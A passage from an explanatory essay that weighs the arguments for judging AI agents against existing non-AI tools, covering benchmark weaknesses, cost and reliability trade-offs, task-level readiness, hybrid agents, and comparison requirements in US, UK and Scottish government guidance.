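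A simple competitor can also show that a test is too easy. On WebVoyager, a search agent that couldn't fill in a form solved about half of a sample of tasks. A program that did nothing would presumably have missed this problem, because it would have failed nearly all of the tasks. But on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a program that did nothing exposed the flaw, even though it isn't a tool any airline would use. This argument therefore supports comparing agents with several simple competitors, not just the existing tool.

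Comparing an agent with an existing tool also draws attention to predictability, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. Schulz and colleagues could trace the script's errors to one bug, but they left explaining the difference between the agent's two rounds to future work. They also had to spread the patients over five days because usage limits on the language model allowed only about 16 patients a day. A clinic could pay for a higher limit, which it wouldn't need with a script.

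Predictable tools can still be wrong, as the bugs in the clinical calculators showed, but their errors are usually easier to trace and fix.

Another argument for using the existing tool is that a fair comparison discourages overclaiming, such as McGreivy and Hakim found in papers on fluid equations. It can also encourage researchers to limit their claims. Sen and colleagues found that grep usually beat embedding search, but they limit this finding to questions about long chat histories and don't claim that grep is better in general. However, researchers can still overclaim by leaving out comparisons that their method lost, and McGreivy and Hakim suspect that such omissions are common.

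### One assistant for thousands of tasks

The most serious objection is that people often buy an assistant to do many different jobs. A comparison on one task counts the assistant's weaknesses at that task but ignores the other jobs it can do. Each of those jobs might need a separate tool that somebody would have to find or build, and then maintain. This is partly why some teams in the survey by Pan and colleagues had no single baseline.

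Suppose an office has 1,000 different small jobs, each done 20 times a year and all similar to the invoice task that Průcha and colleagues tested. Writing 1,000 scripts would cost about $188,000 more in developer time than writing 1,000 prompts. The scripts would save only about $5,600 a year in running costs, so recovering the extra cost would take more than 30 years.

Reliability can change this result a lot. If the agent failed four runs in ten, as it did in that test, and each failure cost $5 to fix, the scripts would save about $45,600 a year and recover their cost in about four years. Ten runs of one task are too few to estimate a real office's failure rate, but the example shows that an agent's range is worth much less if someone has to keep correcting its mistakes.

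An assistant that can attempt many tasks also won't necessarily do them all equally well. In *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (Li and Ye, 2026), experts rated how ready 127 tasks from IT departments in financial services were for an agent. The rating combined a task's difficulty with other factors, such as how much regulation applied to it. The seven tasks involved in designing software architecture covered all four levels of readiness, with compiling the design document at the most ready level and deciding on the architecture at the least ready.

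In a pilot, agents completed 95% of the tasks at the easiest level without help, about 70% at the second and about 40% at the third. An organisation that judged the whole activity at once would probably give agents some tasks they can't do and withhold some they can. This supports comparing agents with existing tools one task at a time, even for a general assistant, although an organisation with thousands of tasks can realistically do this only for the frequent or important ones.

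A general assistant also takes work to set up for each task. Li and Ye's pilot teams spent about four hours writing instructions for each prompt. A standard template cut this to one hour and raised the completion rate on six easy tasks from 75% to 95%.

However, the study didn't compare agents with ordinary software, and a task's readiness for an agent isn't a reason to use one. One task at the easiest level was scanning code for faults without running it, which conventional programs have done for decades. Tasks with clear rules are easy for an agent, but they are also the most likely to have a script already.

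### Help that the test supplies free

Many older tools need a skilled user or carefully formatted input, such as the findings that doctors prepared for DXplain or the PDDL that a planner reads. If researchers provide the skill or input themselves and evaluate only the steps that follow, they make the older tool look easier to use than it is.

One reply is to include the preparation in the tool's cost, because ten minutes of a doctor's time would be worth far more than most model calls cost. But the preparation adds little cost when the doctor has just examined the patient.

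Tests can favor the AI system in the same way, as when researchers gave chatbots the full written scenarios from the British medical trial. A fair test should start with what the user would actually have, such as an unsorted note or a vague complaint, and end with what the user does with the answer.

### Results that age within months

In July 2025, Goebel and Zips concluded from their comparison with Fast Downward that even the best language models weren't robust planners and needed to work with conventional planners. Corrêa and colleagues first posted their paper four months later, and in its current version Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the strongest planner they tested. The two papers used different tasks, but a company that kept relying on the first would have badly underestimated language models.

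Prices also change quickly, as Erol and colleagues found, so spending money on a script is riskier. Suppose the cost of running an agent halves every year and a script costs almost nothing to run. A script that saves $100 in its first year will save $50 in its second and $25 in its third, and never more than $200 in total. If the script cost $300 more to build than the agent, its better accuracy would have to be worth at least the remaining $100.

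But some old results go out of date more slowly than others. A calculator with the right formula and values is already correct, so a better model can only match it. Better models can't help investors as a group beat an index fund, either. Existing tools also improve, as BM25 did when Hsu and colleagues changed its settings.

Comparisons can go out of date as models change, so the practical answer is to date each one and make it easy to repeat. Repeating a comparison is simple in planning, where a program can check any new model's plans automatically. It is much harder in a trial with people, which can take a year to publish and may describe models that nobody still uses.

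### Agents that use the tool themselves

An agent can often call the existing tool, so choosing between them may be unnecessary. Subramanian and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet control of a computer and asked it seven questions about company filings. It typically opened the PDF in a web browser and used Ctrl+F to search for words. It answered the questions accurately, but seven questions are too few to show how reliable it was.

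Rules written by people can also make an agent more reliable. Li and Ye cite earlier work in which adding a company's process rules to language-model agents cut their failure rate from 16% to 1%.

This objection changes the comparison, but the buyer still has to compare the hybrid with the tool on its own to decide whether adding the agent is worth the money. On the Gujarat financial report, the agent with plain grep cost about 15 cents for each extra correct answer, compared with a language model that made one BM25 search. An accountant would gladly pay that, but the operator of a free public search page might not.

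An evaluation should also compare the hybrid with the agent alone, because tools can make a model perform worse, as they did for some models on clinical calculations.

### Who chooses and sets up the competitor

Researchers can decide the result by choosing a poor tool for comparison or setting up a good one badly, as in many of the papers on fluids. They can also choose tasks that favour the simpler tool, as Tamang and colleagues did when they added questions they expected to be hard for embedding search.

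Even an unbiased comparison can leave it unclear which part of a system made it win. Sen and colleagues argue that the search method, the way results reach the model and the program that runs the agent should count as one system, because changing any of them can change the ranking. On this view, a headline that one search method beat another oversimplifies the result, even if its numbers are correct.

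Testing on new tasks is a partial remedy, since a system tuned to the old ones gets no advantage. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the agent benchmarks they examined lacked a suitable set of held-back tasks. Seven had none, and there was no sign of plans to add one. Researchers can also ask supporters of each tool to set it up, and give both groups the same time and money.

This is less of a problem for a buyer than for a researcher. The clinic only needs to compare the agent it is thinking of buying with the script it has or could afford, not the best possible agent with the best possible script.

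### What a win or a loss doesn't prove

Beating a poor tool doesn't make an AI system safe. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, even the lowest accuracy for a language model was five times that of the worst symptom checker, but the model was still wrong in about four cases in ten. A buyer therefore needs a minimum standard as well as a comparison with the existing tool.

People can also read too much into an AI system's loss to an existing tool. GPT-4 found fewer diagnoses than DXplain, but it found four that DXplain missed, so a doctor using DXplain might still have benefited from adding GPT-4. A loss on one task is also weak evidence about other tasks. For example, an assistant that can't outperform an index fund may still be very good at explaining basic investing concepts.

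### What official guidance requires

Governments generally accept that an AI system should have to compete with the alternatives, but their guidance differs in how firmly it says so.

*AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of a voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is revising. It recommends comparing expected benefits and costs with "appropriate benchmarks" before initially deciding whether to go ahead. It also recommends considering "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". This second recommendation is meant to reduce risk, so an organisation could follow it without working out whether a cheaper tool would do the job equally well.

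In its comments on a 2022 draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, asked for substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all, including how to consider non-AI alternatives. The final core document covers those alternatives in a single line. NIST's accompanying playbook adds a suggestion that organisations set up a process for considering methods that are only partly automated or not automated at all, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the American privacy organisation EPIC.

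US federal agencies have firmer rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2024, its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, covered AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had to document the AI's expected benefit, preferably with numbers. If they couldn't quantify it, their analysis should show that AI was "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies".

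In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced this with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the new memorandum kept the earlier requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring. The memorandum also kept a revised comparison requirement. Before deploying "high-impact" AI, an agency must now assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and summarise the direct costs and any expected savings.

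Unlike the old one, the new requirement applies even when an agency has numbers, but the agency has to consider only what it does now. If staff copy benefit claims by hand and the agency wants an agent to process them instead, it must compare the agent with the staff, but need not compare it with a script that nobody has written yet. The old wording at least pointed towards such alternatives. The new wording also doesn't say that AI has to be the better option.

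The rule covers only AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect, for example on someone's rights, health or access to public services. An agent that only fetched medical reports probably wouldn't be covered. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. Robotic process automation doesn't count as AI under the memorandum, so an agency can keep an ordinary script without this paperwork.

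The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) comes closest to making the existing tool the yardstick. It tells departments to focus on problems that only AI can solve or where AI "offers significant advantages over existing techniques", and to accept that more established technology may sometimes solve a problem more easily. Early research with users should provide baseline figures for judging the project later.

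The playbook also distinguishes how well a model performs from how well the whole service performs. It gives the example of an accurate algorithm whose users misunderstand or ignore its output, much as many people did with the chatbots' suggestions in the British medical trial. Departments that follow this advice would need to test both the system alone and people using it.

The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* is shorter and plainer. Its checklist includes whether a simpler solution could achieve the same outcome, and it says that not using AI can be the right decision.

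### Whether organisations make the comparison

It is hard to tell from public records whether US agencies follow the rule. They had until April 2026 to document that they met the requirements for high-impact AI, and must report this to OMB in periodic reviews, in their annual inventories or on request. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers, and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not actually so. These summaries could show where an agency avoided the comparison, but not how well other agencies carried it out.

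Agencies report even less about everyday AI products. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets them certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products on a form instead of reporting each one, unless the use is high-impact, because OMB considers it impracticable to report them all individually. Knowing that an agency uses a chatbot doesn't show whether the agency compared it with the search page or template it had before.

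Most respondents to the survey by Pan and colleagues hadn't compared their agent with any non-agentic alternative. Government agencies may do better because they have a formal requirement, or worse if staff treat the assessment as a form to fill in after the decision.

Companies that sell language models also advise customers to consider simpler options. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* (2024) recommends finding the simplest solution possible and adding complexity only when needed, which might mean not building an agent at all. OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) tells developers to check that a task needs an agent, because conventional software with fixed rules may be enough. This advice is fairly credible because both companies earn more when customers use their models more. But Anthropic's simpler option is often a single call to a language model rather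 than the tool the customer already has.

Schulz and colleagues reached a similar view after building both a script and an agent. They recommend keeping an agent's instructions short and leaving critical steps, such as filtering and saving reports, to fixed code. Developers who follow this advice will sometimes find that fixed code can do the whole job.
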